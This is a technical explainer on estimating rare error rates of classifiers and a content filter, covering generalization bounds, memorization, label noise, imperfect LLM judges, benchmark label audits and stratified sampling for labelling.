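Many classifiers have continuous parameters, so H is infinite and ln|H| is useless. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d is the size of the largest set of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is three. H can produce at most about (en/d)ᵈ different labelings of n points (e ≈ 2.718), so a term of roughly d · ln(n/d) replaces ln|H|.

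This helps with simple classifiers but hardly at all with neural networks. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) cites an experiment in which a standard network reached 91% training accuracy on ImageNet, a large image dataset, with all its labels replaced by random ones. The network's error on new images was 99.9%. A bound that treats all of a network's possible settings alike has to allow for a gap that large between training error and error on new images. Bounds based on the size of the network's weights can be even looser. Bazinet and colleagues computed one for a small network that reads handwritten digits, and it came to about 300 million percent, far above the maximum possible error rate of 100 percent.

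Compression bounds avoid this by treating some classifiers as more likely than others. Before seeing the data, the team gives each classifier h a prior weight P(h), with all weights summing to at most 1, and divides the permitted risk δ among the classifiers in proportion to their weights. The term ln|H| then becomes ln(1/P(h)). If the weight halves with every extra bit in the classifier's description, this term is 0.693 times the description's length in bits. A network with billions of parameters can therefore have a useful bound if it still works after the team compresses it to a small file, but the guarantee covers the compressed version.

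PAC-Bayes bounds (the first part stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to a learner that outputs a probability distribution Q over classifiers. The complexity term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far training has moved Q from the prior P. In the form that Bazinet and colleagues use, the gap is at most

√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

This bounds the average error of classifiers drawn from Q. If Q puts all its weight on one classifier h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), as in a compression bound.

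The prior may depend on data, as long as the bound is computed on other data. Bazinet and colleagues trained an image classifier on 60–70% of the available training images, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound on the rest. Further training moved the distribution very little from the prior (KL was about 1.6), so the remaining images served almost as a held-out sample. The bound was 14.0%, and the classifier's test error was 11.3%.

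### The tightest bounds for large models

Much of the work on language models bounds the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) analysed the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Its bound on the generalization gap is typically about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits), compared with a training loss of about 2 and a loss of 11 for random guessing. The bound averages over new next tokens in the model's training contexts, so it doesn't cover new documents. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports bounds of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, where random guessing scores 15.6, and 13.60 for Gemma-2B, where random guessing scores 18.0.

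Accuracy is closer to what an evaluator needs, and Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound it in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on four kinds of task, including mathematics and programming, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million examples each. They treated the pretrained model as fixed, so the description of the model only had to cover the changes made by fine-tuning. To keep that description short, they first trained a large update, then trained a second copy of the model to imitate the result with very few adjustable numbers, and rounded each number to one of five levels. Because the model's outputs are random, they treated the randomness as a second input with a known distribution, which makes the answer a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model.

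The resulting 95% bounds on accuracy are 6 to 11 percentage points below the compressed models' measured accuracy. This seems to be the best published result for language models of this size, but the gap is still several thousand times larger than a target error rate of 1 in 100,000. A held-out test of about 4,000 prompts would give a margin of 1.9 points, even with Hoeffding's inequality. The proof also requires the pretrained model to be independent of the fine-tuning examples, which is hard to confirm when the examples come from public datasets.

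Zhu and colleagues state that their bounds hold only if deployment data follow the training distribution. With labelled data from a new distribution, they can bound accuracy there too. This is a test-set bound, with no compression penalty, because nobody used the new data to choose the model.

Bazinet and colleagues found something similar with image classifiers. A model can be wrong only where a second model is wrong or the two disagree, so they bounded the first model's error using a second model whose error is easier to bound. Measuring disagreement requires no labels. Their tightest bounds, at 99% confidence, were 1.79% on handwritten digits and 17.36% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for models with test errors of 0.50% and 5.84%. The second model had the same architecture as the first, but they trained it on a random subset of the data and tested it on the rest. Testing the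 original models directly on 10,000 labelled images would give bounds of about 0.7% and 6.4%, so the indirect method is useful mainly when all the labelled examples have been used for training.

### How much training data reaches a rare slice

A slice with share q contributes about nq of the n training examples. With 100 million examples, a slice that makes up one request in a billion contributes 0.1 examples on average, so there is a 90% chance that the training set contains none. The filter will still receive such a request about every 100 days.

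The Good–Turing estimate measures how much of the distribution lies in such gaps. Suppose every input belongs to one of many types, and type i has probability pᵢ. The expected number of types that appear exactly once in n examples is the sum of n · pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The probability that an example drawn after the first n − 1 belongs to a type not yet seen is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The two differ only by the factor n, so

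probability of an unseen type ≈ (number of types seen exactly once) / n

If 800 of the filter's 10,000 harmful training requests are each the only one of its type, about 8% of future harmful requests, or 80 a day, will be of types absent from training. This estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If types are broad topics, almost none will appear only once, and if they are exact wordings, almost all will. The estimate also doesn't measure whether the filter gets the unseen types wrong, since it may have learned enough from related types to classify them correctly.

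### When accuracy requires memorization

Feldman's long-tail argument concerns types of input that appear only once in the training set. A classifier memorizes an example's label if it predicts that label after training with the example but would be unlikely to after training without it. Feldman shows that a classifier may need to memorize labels to get close to the lowest possible error, although older theory treated memorization as a fault.

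In his model, the learner doesn't know how common each type is and often can't infer a type's label from other types. A type that appears once in n examples may be a freak that will never return, or it may have a frequency of around 1/n, in which case its label is worth knowing. The learner can't tell which, so it should fit both. Feldman proves that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single-example types that the classifier gets wrong)

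where τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type, given that it appeared exactly once.

He works out the case of 50,000 examples and 50,000 types whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common type has frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their type, so by the Good–Turing identity, about 17% of future inputs belong to unseen types. With two equally likely labels, even the best learner gets half of those inputs wrong, which gives an error rate of 8.5%. If a learner also guesses on the types it saw only once, its error rate is another 4 percentage points higher.

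The result depends on the shape of the tail and on the data having many distinct types. If no types have frequencies near 1/n, and the rare ones are far rarer, ignoring the only example of a type adds almost no error. *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) contrasts the case of many distinct types with models in which each class is a single noisy cluster, where memorizing rare noisy examples is unnecessary.

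For language models, the most doubtful assumption is probably that a type's label can't be inferred from other types. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that models can combine memorized rare examples, which would help with some unseen combinations. According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets.

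In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the argument on images. They trained 2,000 models on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and compared each image's accuracy between models that had trained on it and models that hadn't. By their threshold, about 32% of training images were memorized. Removing those images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,298 test images, 2.6% of the test set, whose accuracy depended noticeably on a single training image. In most of the pairs they inspected, the two images looked alike, as the theory predicts.

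This is good evidence that the mechanism exists, though the effect on overall accuracy was modest, and memorization played a much smaller role on handwritten digits, which vary less. Evaluators therefore have reason to distrust training accuracy on rare inputs. Feldman notes that the expected gap between training and true accuracy equals the average amount of memorization, so training accuracy is most misleading on the rare examples that a classifier has to memorize.

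### Learning curves

Instead of proving a bound, a team can train on increasing amounts of data and extrapolate the improvement. For language models, the loss on new text closely follows a power law. Finzi and colleagues give it as

loss = c + A/Nᵅ + B/nᵝ

where N is the number of parameters, n is the number of training tokens, c is the loss that no model can avoid, and researchers fit the other constants to data. One published fit puts β at 0.37. Ten times as much data then leaves 43% of the last term. If an error rate fell at this pace with no floor, reducing it from 0.1% to 0.001% would take about 250,000 times as much data.

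Average error can fall smoothly while the error on some types of input hasn't improved at all. In a simple model, a classifier gets a type wrong until it has trained on one example of it. After n training examples, the expected error on a type with probability p is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays near 100% until n approaches 1/p and then drops quickly. The average over all types is the unseen probability from the Good–Turing calculation. If the k-th most common type has a probability proportional to 1/k², this average falls as a power law, 1/√n, even though no individual type's error follows a power law.

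As the training set grows from one million to 100 million examples, the average error in this model falls from 0.07% to 0.007%, but the expected error on a one-in-a-billion type falls only from 99.9% to 90%. Real classifiers do generalize between types, so their error on rare slices may fall sooner. The curve of average error can't show whether this happens, and plotting a curve for a rare slice requires labelled cases from that slice.

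### Wrong labels in the training data

All of these calculations so far assume correct training labels. Suppose each label in a two-class problem is flipped at random with probability η. A classifier with true error rate e then disagrees with the recorded labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)e

so the flips shrink the difference between a good classifier and a worse one by a factor of 1 − 2η. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, which multiplies the data requirement by about 1/(1 − 2η)². The factor is 1.6 for 10% flips, 2.8 for 20% and 25 for 40%. At 50%, the labels contain no information.

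Flipped labels are therefore fairly harmless at low rates if they are evenly spread, but not if they are concentrated in a rare slice. Suppose annotators marked 4,000 of the filter's 10,000 harmful training requests as harmless. Across all 100 million examples, the flip rate is only 0.004%, so by the formula almost no extra data is needed. Within the harmful slice the rate is 40%, which makes the 10,000 examples about as informative as 400 correctly labelled ones. If annotators consistently mislabel more than half of some type of harmful request, the filter will learn to let that type through, and more data labelled the same way will reinforce the mistake.

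Errors are also more likely to be concentrated than spread evenly. Feldman observes that in most benchmark datasets the wrong labels fall mainly on atypical examples. A wrong label on a common type does little damage because the type's other examples outweigh it, but if a type has only one example, nothing corrects a wrong label. Fitting that one label is still best if it is more likely to be right than any other, but if it is wrong, the classifier may misclassify the whole type.

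### Robust classifiers can need more data

Low adversarial error can require far more training data than low ordinary error. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) describes experiments with networks trained to resist an adversary who may change every input value by up to a fixed amount. The training sets were class-balanced subsets of increasing size. Reaching any given test accuracy took significantly more examples against the adversary than on unaltered inputs.

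A classifier can need more training data to withstand an adversary than to classify ordinary inputs accurately. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, which average +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 5. The learner reverses the signs of the training examples from the second class, averages all the examples, and assigns a new input to the first class if its dot product with that average is positive. One training example is enough for over 99.9% accuracy on ordinary inputs, because the errors in the 10,000 coordinates mostly cancel out. But an adversary who can move each coordinate by 0.5 can push all of them in the harmful direction, and fools this classifier almost every time. With 16 training examples, the classifier is over 99.9% accurate even against the same adversary.

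In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) prove that, for normally distributed and two-valued data under the same kind of attack, more data can at first widen the gap in ordinary test error between adversarially trained and standard models. They also identify when the gap starts to narrow.

*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) gives a more extreme result for arbitrary sets of permitted changes. It constructs a class with a VC dimension of at most 1, which is easy to learn in the ordinary sense, and a set of permitted changes. If the learner must choose a classifier from that class, no finite number of examples is enough to learn it robustly. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) states that a learner allowed to output classifiers from outside the class can robustly learn any class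 of finite VC dimension, although the number of examples is sometimes exponential in that dimension. These are worst cases over constructed classes and changes, so a real filter may not need that much data. But when the learner must stay within its class, the VC dimension alone isn't enough to turn a training-set size into a guarantee against rewordings.

Some of the extra data can be unlabelled. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the expected adversarial loss into a part for ordinary accuracy and a part for whether predictions stay the same under permitted changes. Only the first part needs labels. A team could take unlabelled requests from traffic, generate rewordings that ask for the same thing, and train the filter to give every version the same answer. This reduces inconsistency but doesn't penalize a filter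 that lets a harmful request through in every wording.

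## Correcting for wrong labels and unreliable judges

The bounds from a held-out sample assume that the judge labels every case correctly. In practice, the judge is a person working quickly, a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, or another language model, and all of these make mistakes. A few wrong labels hardly change the result when a classifier is wrong 20% of the time, but when it is wrong once in a thousand cases, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the classifier's.

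### How the judge's mistakes enter the measured rate

Let Se (sensitivity) be the share of true errors that the judge catches, and Sp (specificity) the share of correct outputs that it passes. Some of the judge's flags are errors it caught and the rest are correct outputs it wrongly flagged, so it flags outputs at a rate of

p = e·Se + (1 − e)(1 − Sp)

Suppose the true error rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of errors but wrongly flags 1% of correct outputs. This judge is right about 99% of the time. In 100,000 outputs, it flags 90 of the 100 errors and 999 of the 99,900 correct outputs. The measured error rate is 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flags are wrong. If engineers halve the true error rate, the measured rate falls only to 1.04%. With the same judge and a true error rate of 20%, the measured rate would be 18.8%, which is close enough for most purposes.

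Wrong labels distort the filter's measured miss rate even more. Suppose the labellers of the 20,000 random requests mark 0.1% of the harmless ones as harmful. The sample then contains about 20 mislabelled requests and two that really are harmful. The filter correctly lets the 20 through, but the test counts each of them as a miss. The measured miss rate is about 91%, although the true rate is 5%.

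### The Rogan–Gladen correction and its cost

If Se and Sp are known, the evaluator can undo the distortion. Collecting the terms that contain e gives p = (1 − Sp) + e(Se + Sp − 1), and solving for e gives

e = (p − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 and long used in epidemiology. In the example, (1.089% − 1%)/0.89 gives 0.1%, the true error rate. The denominator is Youden's index J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags errors and correct outputs at the same rate.

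In practice, Se and Sp are estimates from cases that people have checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and give its approximate variance. With n judged outputs, m₀ human-checked correct outputs and m₁ human-checked errors, it is

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − e)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + e²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

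Because the variance is divided by J², a judge with J = 0.5 gives four times the variance of a judge with J = 1 for the same numerator. When errors are rare, the factor e² makes the last term in the brackets very small, and the evaluator can shrink the first term by running the judge on more outputs. Neither reduces the middle term, which depends on how many correct outputs people have checked.

To measure the judge's 1% false-flag rate with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, people have to check 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0005² = 39,600 correct outputs. The corrected error rate then has a standard error of about 0.056 points, so the 95% interval around 0.1% still includes zero. If people instead labelled 39,600 random outputs without using the judge, they would find about 40 errors, and the standard error would be 0.016 points, about 3.5 times smaller.

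Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats using the same human labels directly, assuming unlimited judge labels. If a judge is right on 90% of errors and 90% of correct outputs, the correction is better only when the true error rate is between 17% and 83%. For it to be better in the example, the judge would have to wrongly flag fewer than about 7 in 10,000 correct outputs. Lee and colleagues also tested seven language-model judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though one judge was on an easier benchmark. These benchmarks measure how often one model beats another, which is much easier for this method to estimate than a rare error rate.

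Small calibration sets can produce impossible corrected rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one film catalogue from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The judge had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so the correction set any measured rate below 3.2% to zero. But three mistakes in 94 pairs are consistent with a true false-match rate anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%, so a corrected rate of zero from such a judge is not evidence that errors are rare.

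A 0% error rate from a judge puts no limit on the true rate unless there are also human labels, according to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model agents that handle transactions. The study describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one batch. If human labels show that a judge catches at least a share Se of errors, and it flags none of n outputs, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/(n·Se). For a judge that catches a fifth of errors, this is five times the ordinary bound of 3/n.

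### Measured error rates of judges

Judges that score responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, are among the best documented. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) report that their judge, a group of language models, passed 16.4% of hazardous responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. They measured these rates on 859 human-labelled responses, generated from 15 requests, 10 attacks and 12 systems. Nine people read 40 of the responses, and one person labelled each of the others. The team also used these 859 responses to choose among candidate judges, which tends to make the chosen judge look more accurate than it is.

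These error rates don't fit the benchmark's own results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of hazardous ones should flag at least 37.9% of any large set, but this judge flagged only 11.08% of responses to plain requests and 18.65% of responses to jailbreaks. The Rogan–Gladen correction therefore gives estimated hazard rates of −59% and −42%. The judge must have behaved differently on the benchmark's 264 requests and eight systems than on the human-labelled set, possibly because the benchmark produced more plain refusals, which are easy to judge.

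Maple and colleagues caution against reading the absolute rates as precise estimates. They consider the relative grades usable because the same judge graded every system, so some of its error should cancel, though perhaps not evenly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives reasons to doubt relative grades too. When one judge graded two models' answers to biology questions, its J was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Applying one model's calibration to both can reverse a comparison. In one of Fiedler's tests, it gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. In a simulation where J differed by 0.3 between the models, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one.

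The *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) shows that human labels need checking too. Five FAR.AI experts labelled 600 responses to jailbreak attempts. Compared with their labels, the automated judge appeared to miss 74 of 260 successful jailbreaks (28.5%) and wrongly flag 10 of 340 failed ones. Among biological requests, it appeared to miss 21 of 61 successes (95% interval for the miss rate: 24% to 47%). Reviewers then relabelled all 84 disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts. They found that the judge had been right in 18, which lowered the overall miss rate to 58 of 246 (23.6%). The biological miss rate hardly changed, at 20 of 60.

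The first round of human labels recorded five successful jailbreaks in 100 responses from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the judge flagged none of them. All five labels turned out to be wrong, so the model's entire measured failure rate came from labelling mistakes. The relabelling somewhat favored the judge, because it covered only cases where the judge and the first labeller disagreed and left any errors they shared uncorrected.

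A judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on rare failures. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two human-labelled sets of 400 and 330 responses. The smaller set left out refusals and contained 73 successful jailbreaks. One judge was right on 85.5% of that set, but only 64.7% of its flags were correct, which implies 30 wrong flags out of 85. The best judge wrongly flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful jailbreaks. If that rate held for a system that is jailbroken once in 1,000 attempts, the judge would report a failure rate of about 4%. The best judge came first on both sets, but its lead needs some caution because its developers also created the larger set.

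An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, kept the judging prompt fixed and changed only the language model used as the judge. The reported success rate of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. In one example, a request for ways to mine cryptocurrency on hacked devices got advice on investigating a hacked wallet, and a judge scored this as a successful jailbreak. Their alternative uses a model to infer, from the response alone, what request it answers, and then tests whether the inferred request matches the real one better than similar decoys do. This cut the range for the same attack from 82 percentage points to 12, but missed some real successes. All the judges were fairly small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, so larger ones may disagree less.

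### Intervals that allow for an imperfect judge

Several recent methods combine many judge labels with a few human ones and include uncertainty about the judge's accuracy in the interval. Lee and colleagues adjust the Rogan–Gladen interval by adding imaginary successes and failures to each count. In 10,000 simulated tests per setting, the adjusted interval's coverage was close to 95%, while intervals from raw judge labels almost never contained the true value. The lowest nonzero rate they simulated was 5%, so these results don't establish that the method works at 0.1%.

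A method called prediction-powered inference starts from the error rate in a random sample that people have labelled. It then corrects for how the judge's flag rate in that sample differs from its flag rate on the full set:

estimate = human-labelled error rate + λ × (flag rate on the full set − flag rate in the sample)

If the sample contains unusually few flagged outputs, it probably also contains unusually few errors, so the correction raises the estimate. In the version called PPI++, the evaluator picks the λ that minimizes the variance. If the judge is useless, this λ is near zero and the judge has little effect on the estimate. In the 0.1% example, flags carry so little information about errors that the best λ is about 0.08, and using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by only about 7%.

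Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-labelled cases represent the full set, including its error rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction allows the error rates to differ but assumes that the judge's Se and Sp are the same in both sets. This second assumption appears to fail for the MLCommons judge.

An evaluator often only has to decide whether the error rate is below a limit L. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert L into a limit on the judge's flag rate, (1 − Sp) + L(Se + Sp − 1), then lower it to allow for sampling error in both the judge labels and the calibration set. In their main illustration, where L is 25%, 100 human labels plus 10,000 judge labels can beat the human labels alone if the judge is good enough.

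When errors are rare, the margin between the expected flag rate and the converted limit is tiny. If L is 0.2% and the true error rate is 0.1%, the expected flag rate is 1.089% and the converted limit is 1.178%. Even with unlimited judge labels, a 50% chance of passing requires about 34,000 outputs that people have confirmed are correct. If people do all the judging, the same chance requires about 4,600 random outputs.

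Feng and colleagues claim a guarantee for finite samples, but their cutoff uses a normal approximation and the estimated Se and Sp. If the judge makes no mistakes on the calibration set, the estimated uncertainty in its error rates is zero, just as for a classifier that makes no errors on a test. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by giving the judge's error rates a Jeffreys prior, which leaves some uncertainty even after a perfect calibration result. It also found that 48 calibration cases per condition were too few for a precise corrected figure.

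### Two-stage checking

Instead of correcting for the judge's mistakes, people can check its flags. They relabel every flagged output, plus a random sample of the unflagged ones. The estimated number of errors is then

confirmed errors among the flagged + U × (errors in the unflagged sample / size of that sample)

where U is the number of unflagged outputs. This doesn't require Se or Sp, so it doesn't matter whether the judge's error rates carry over from some other dataset.

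In the example of 100,000 outputs, people would check the 1,089 flagged cases and confirm 90 errors. The other 98,911 outputs contain ten more. If people check 3,000 of these at random, there is a 74% chance that they find no errors. If they find none, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged outputs, or about 99, could still be errors. They can then conclude that the batch contains at least 90 errors and, at 95% confidence, no more than about 189.

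If people had instead labelled the same number of outputs (4,089) at random, they would have found about four errors, and the upper bound would have been 0.22% rather than 0.19%. Two-stage checking lowers the upper bound only slightly, but it raises the lower bound and provides 90 confirmed errors to learn from instead of four. A better judge wouldn't lower the upper bound, because the allowance of 99 missed errors depends almost entirely on how many unflagged outputs people check. To cut that allowance to ten, people would have to check about 30,000 unflagged outputs and find no errors.

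Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the unflagged sample, where each case counts as 33 in the estimate. If reviewers wrongly mark 0.1% of correct outputs as errors, they will mark three in the sample of 3,000, which will add 99 false errors to the estimate. It is worth having a second person check any error found in this sample.

### Audits of benchmark labels

People who audit benchmarks often do only the first half of two-stage checking. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. They used a trained model to flag labels that looked wrong, then showed flagged cases to five paid workers each. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags.

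"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" estimates that, on average across ten datasets, at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong. The estimates range from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings, with 5.8% for ImageNet's validation images. These are lower bounds, because nobody checked the cases that the model hadn't flagged. Even an error rate of 0.15% limits what a test can measure, since 15 of the 10,000 digit labels are wrong and a perfect classifier would therefore appear to make about 15 mistakes.

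Wrong labels can also hide errors. The formula for p treats the judge's mistakes as unrelated to the classifier's, but a classifier trained on similar labels can learn the same mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues looked at mislabelled images for which the workers agreed on a correction. Larger models matched the original, wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often. Similarly, if the filter learned from annotators' mistakes to let some type of harmful request through, test labels from the same annotators will tend to hide those misses.

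Recent coding benchmarks have much higher rates of faulty test items. In SWE-bench Pro, a model must add a feature to existing software, and hidden tests determine whether it succeeded. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for an older benchmark, but the company had withdrawn that advice by July.

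*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind the reversal. OpenAI ran an automated filter over the 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 as possibly broken. Investigator agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. The other 445 tasks didn't get this review, so the audit can't measure how many broken tasks the filter missed. If 5% of those 445 were broken, the total would rise by about 22.

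Some of the broken tasks had tests so strict that they rejected correct programs, which lowers Sp. Others had tests that checked too little and let incomplete programs pass, which lowers Se. The engineers judged the second problem to be the main one in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so the top model failed only 19.7% of tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken, it must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. All of its failures could also be on broken tasks, so the pass rate alone can't show whether the model has any real failures left.

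### When annotators disagree

In some cases no single label is correct. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that Northcutt and colleagues' workers rejected, only 1,428 had a replacement that a majority accepted. For the others, the workers saw both candidate objects in the picture, saw neither, or couldn't agree. In a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, neither label had a majority in 552 of 725 rejected cases. Northcutt and colleagues left such cases out of their corrected accuracy figures because they had no clear right answer.

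Reviewers can also agree more on the final verdict than on the reasons behind it. In the MLCommons benchmark, the nine reviewers' agreement on whether a response was unsafe was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was only 0.54 on whether the response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 on whether it gave practical help, even though the verdict is computed from these two ratings.

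A majority vote among reviewers helps much less when they make the same mistakes, as they tend to on ambiguous cases. If the instructions don't determine the right label, adding reviewers only gives a more precise estimate of how much they disagree.

Leaving out disputed cases changes the distribution, probably by removing the hardest inputs, so it seems better to give a range. If 100,000 outputs include 100 clear errors and 500 that reviewers can't agree on, the error rate is between 0.1% and 0.6%, depending on how many of the disputed ones count as errors. Labelling more outputs won't narrow this range, but the evaluator can do so by writing a more specific rule, as FAR.AI did when it told its labellers that a response can be a successful jailbreak even if it opens with a refusal. The evaluator has to set the rule before anyone sees the results, because with errors this rare, the choice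 of rule can change the measured rate sixfold.

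## Choosing which cases to label

At the end of a day, the filter's team has about ten million requests that the filter let through, a score for each of them, and money for perhaps 20,000 labels. The team can use the scores to label more of the requests that look suspicious than a uniform random sample would include, as long as it knows how likely each request was to be drawn and corrects for this in the estimate.

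### Dividing the pool into strata

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the pool into non-overlapping groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. The groups can depend on anything known before labelling, such as the filter's score or the language of the request. If stratum k makes up a share qₖ of the pool, and êₖ is the observed error rate in a random sample of nₖ of its cases, the estimate of the overall error rate is

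ê = q₁ê₁ + q₂ê₂ + … + qₖêₖ

This is right on average however the evaluator divides the labels, because each êₖ is right on average within its own stratum. The division does affect the variance, which is the sum over all strata of

qₖ² · eₖ(1 − eₖ) / nₖ

(If the sample covers a large part of a stratum, that stratum's term is smaller, and it is zero once people have labelled every case.)

Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the n labels as it has of the pool, so nₖ = qₖn. The variance is then Σₖ qₖeₖ(1 − eₖ)/n. For a simple random sample it is e(1 − e)/n, which is larger by Σₖ qₖ(eₖ − e)²/n. Proportional allocation removes this extra term, which comes from differences between strata, so it is never worse than random sampling when the strata are large.

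Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) show in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* that the best strata for this purpose group cases with similar probabilities of error. They tested the idea on CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, by sorting images into ten strata according to how likely CLIP was predicted to be wrong on each image. This reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about five on photographs of cars and ten on CIFAR-10, but saved no labels on one dataset.

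Savings like these depend on strata in which the classifier is usually wrong. If every stratum has an error rate of at most m, proportional allocation can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/(1 − m), so a tenfold reduction requires a stratum where the classifier is wrong on at least 90% of cases. Such strata can exist when a second, more accurate model confidently disagrees with the first. They are unlikely when errors are so rare that the classifier is right on most of even the most suspicious cases.

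### Neyman allocation

Neyman allocation gives more labels to strata that are large or have variable results. It sets nₖ in proportion to qₖ√(eₖ(1 − eₖ)), which minimizes the variance for a fixed budget. The minimum variance is (Σₖ qₖ√(eₖ(1 − eₖ)))² / n.

To use this rule, the evaluator has to know each stratum's error rate, which is what the labels are supposed to measure. A pilot sample can help when errors are common, but when they are rare it will often find none in a stratum. The stratum's estimated variance is then zero, and the rule gives it no labels. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, use proportional allocation for this reason. The evaluator can instead guess the variances from the classifier's confidence, but confidence can be misleading. On one dataset, Fogliato and colleagues' version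 of Neyman allocation gave too few labels to images on which the model was nearly certain, although its results there varied considerably. On some tasks it did worse than random sampling. Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default and Neyman allocation only when the predictions of error are well calibrated, meaning that the classifier is wrong on about 10% of the cases with a predicted error probability of 10%. They advise particular caution when the test data may differ from the training data.

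### Finding misses and bounding them

Suppose that 40 of the filter's 50 daily misses are among the 10,000 most suspicious requests it let through, and the other ten are scattered among the remaining 9.99 million. The error rate is 0.4% in the suspicious stratum and about one in a million in the rest. Proportional allocation would give the suspicious stratum only 20 of the 20,000 labels and reduce the variance by about 0.3%.

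If the team knew both error rates, Neyman allocation would put about 1,200 labels in the suspicious stratum and 18,800 in the rest. The rest gets most of the labels because it is 999 times as large. A team that mainly wants to find misses would probably label all 10,000 suspicious requests and use the other 10,000 labels on the rest.

The table compares these designs. Each upper bound assumes the most likely number of misses, which is five among the suspicious requests under Neyman allocation and zero among the remaining requests and in the random sample.

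| Design | Suspicious / rest | Expected misses found | Standard error of estimated total | 95% upper bound on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | about 20 / 19,980 | 0.1 | 158 | 1,500 |
| Neyman allocation | 1,200 / 18,800 | 4.8 | 75 | about 1,800 |
| All suspicious requests | 10,000 / 10,000 | 40 | 100 | about 3,040 |

Labelling every suspicious request finds 40 misses, but it doubles the upper bound on total misses. A random sample of 10,000 from the other 9.99 million requests contains no misses, which is consistent with an error rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 misses in addition to the 40 confirmed ones. If a random sample of 20,000 from all requests contains no misses, the total is limited to about 1,500, but engineers have no errors to fix.

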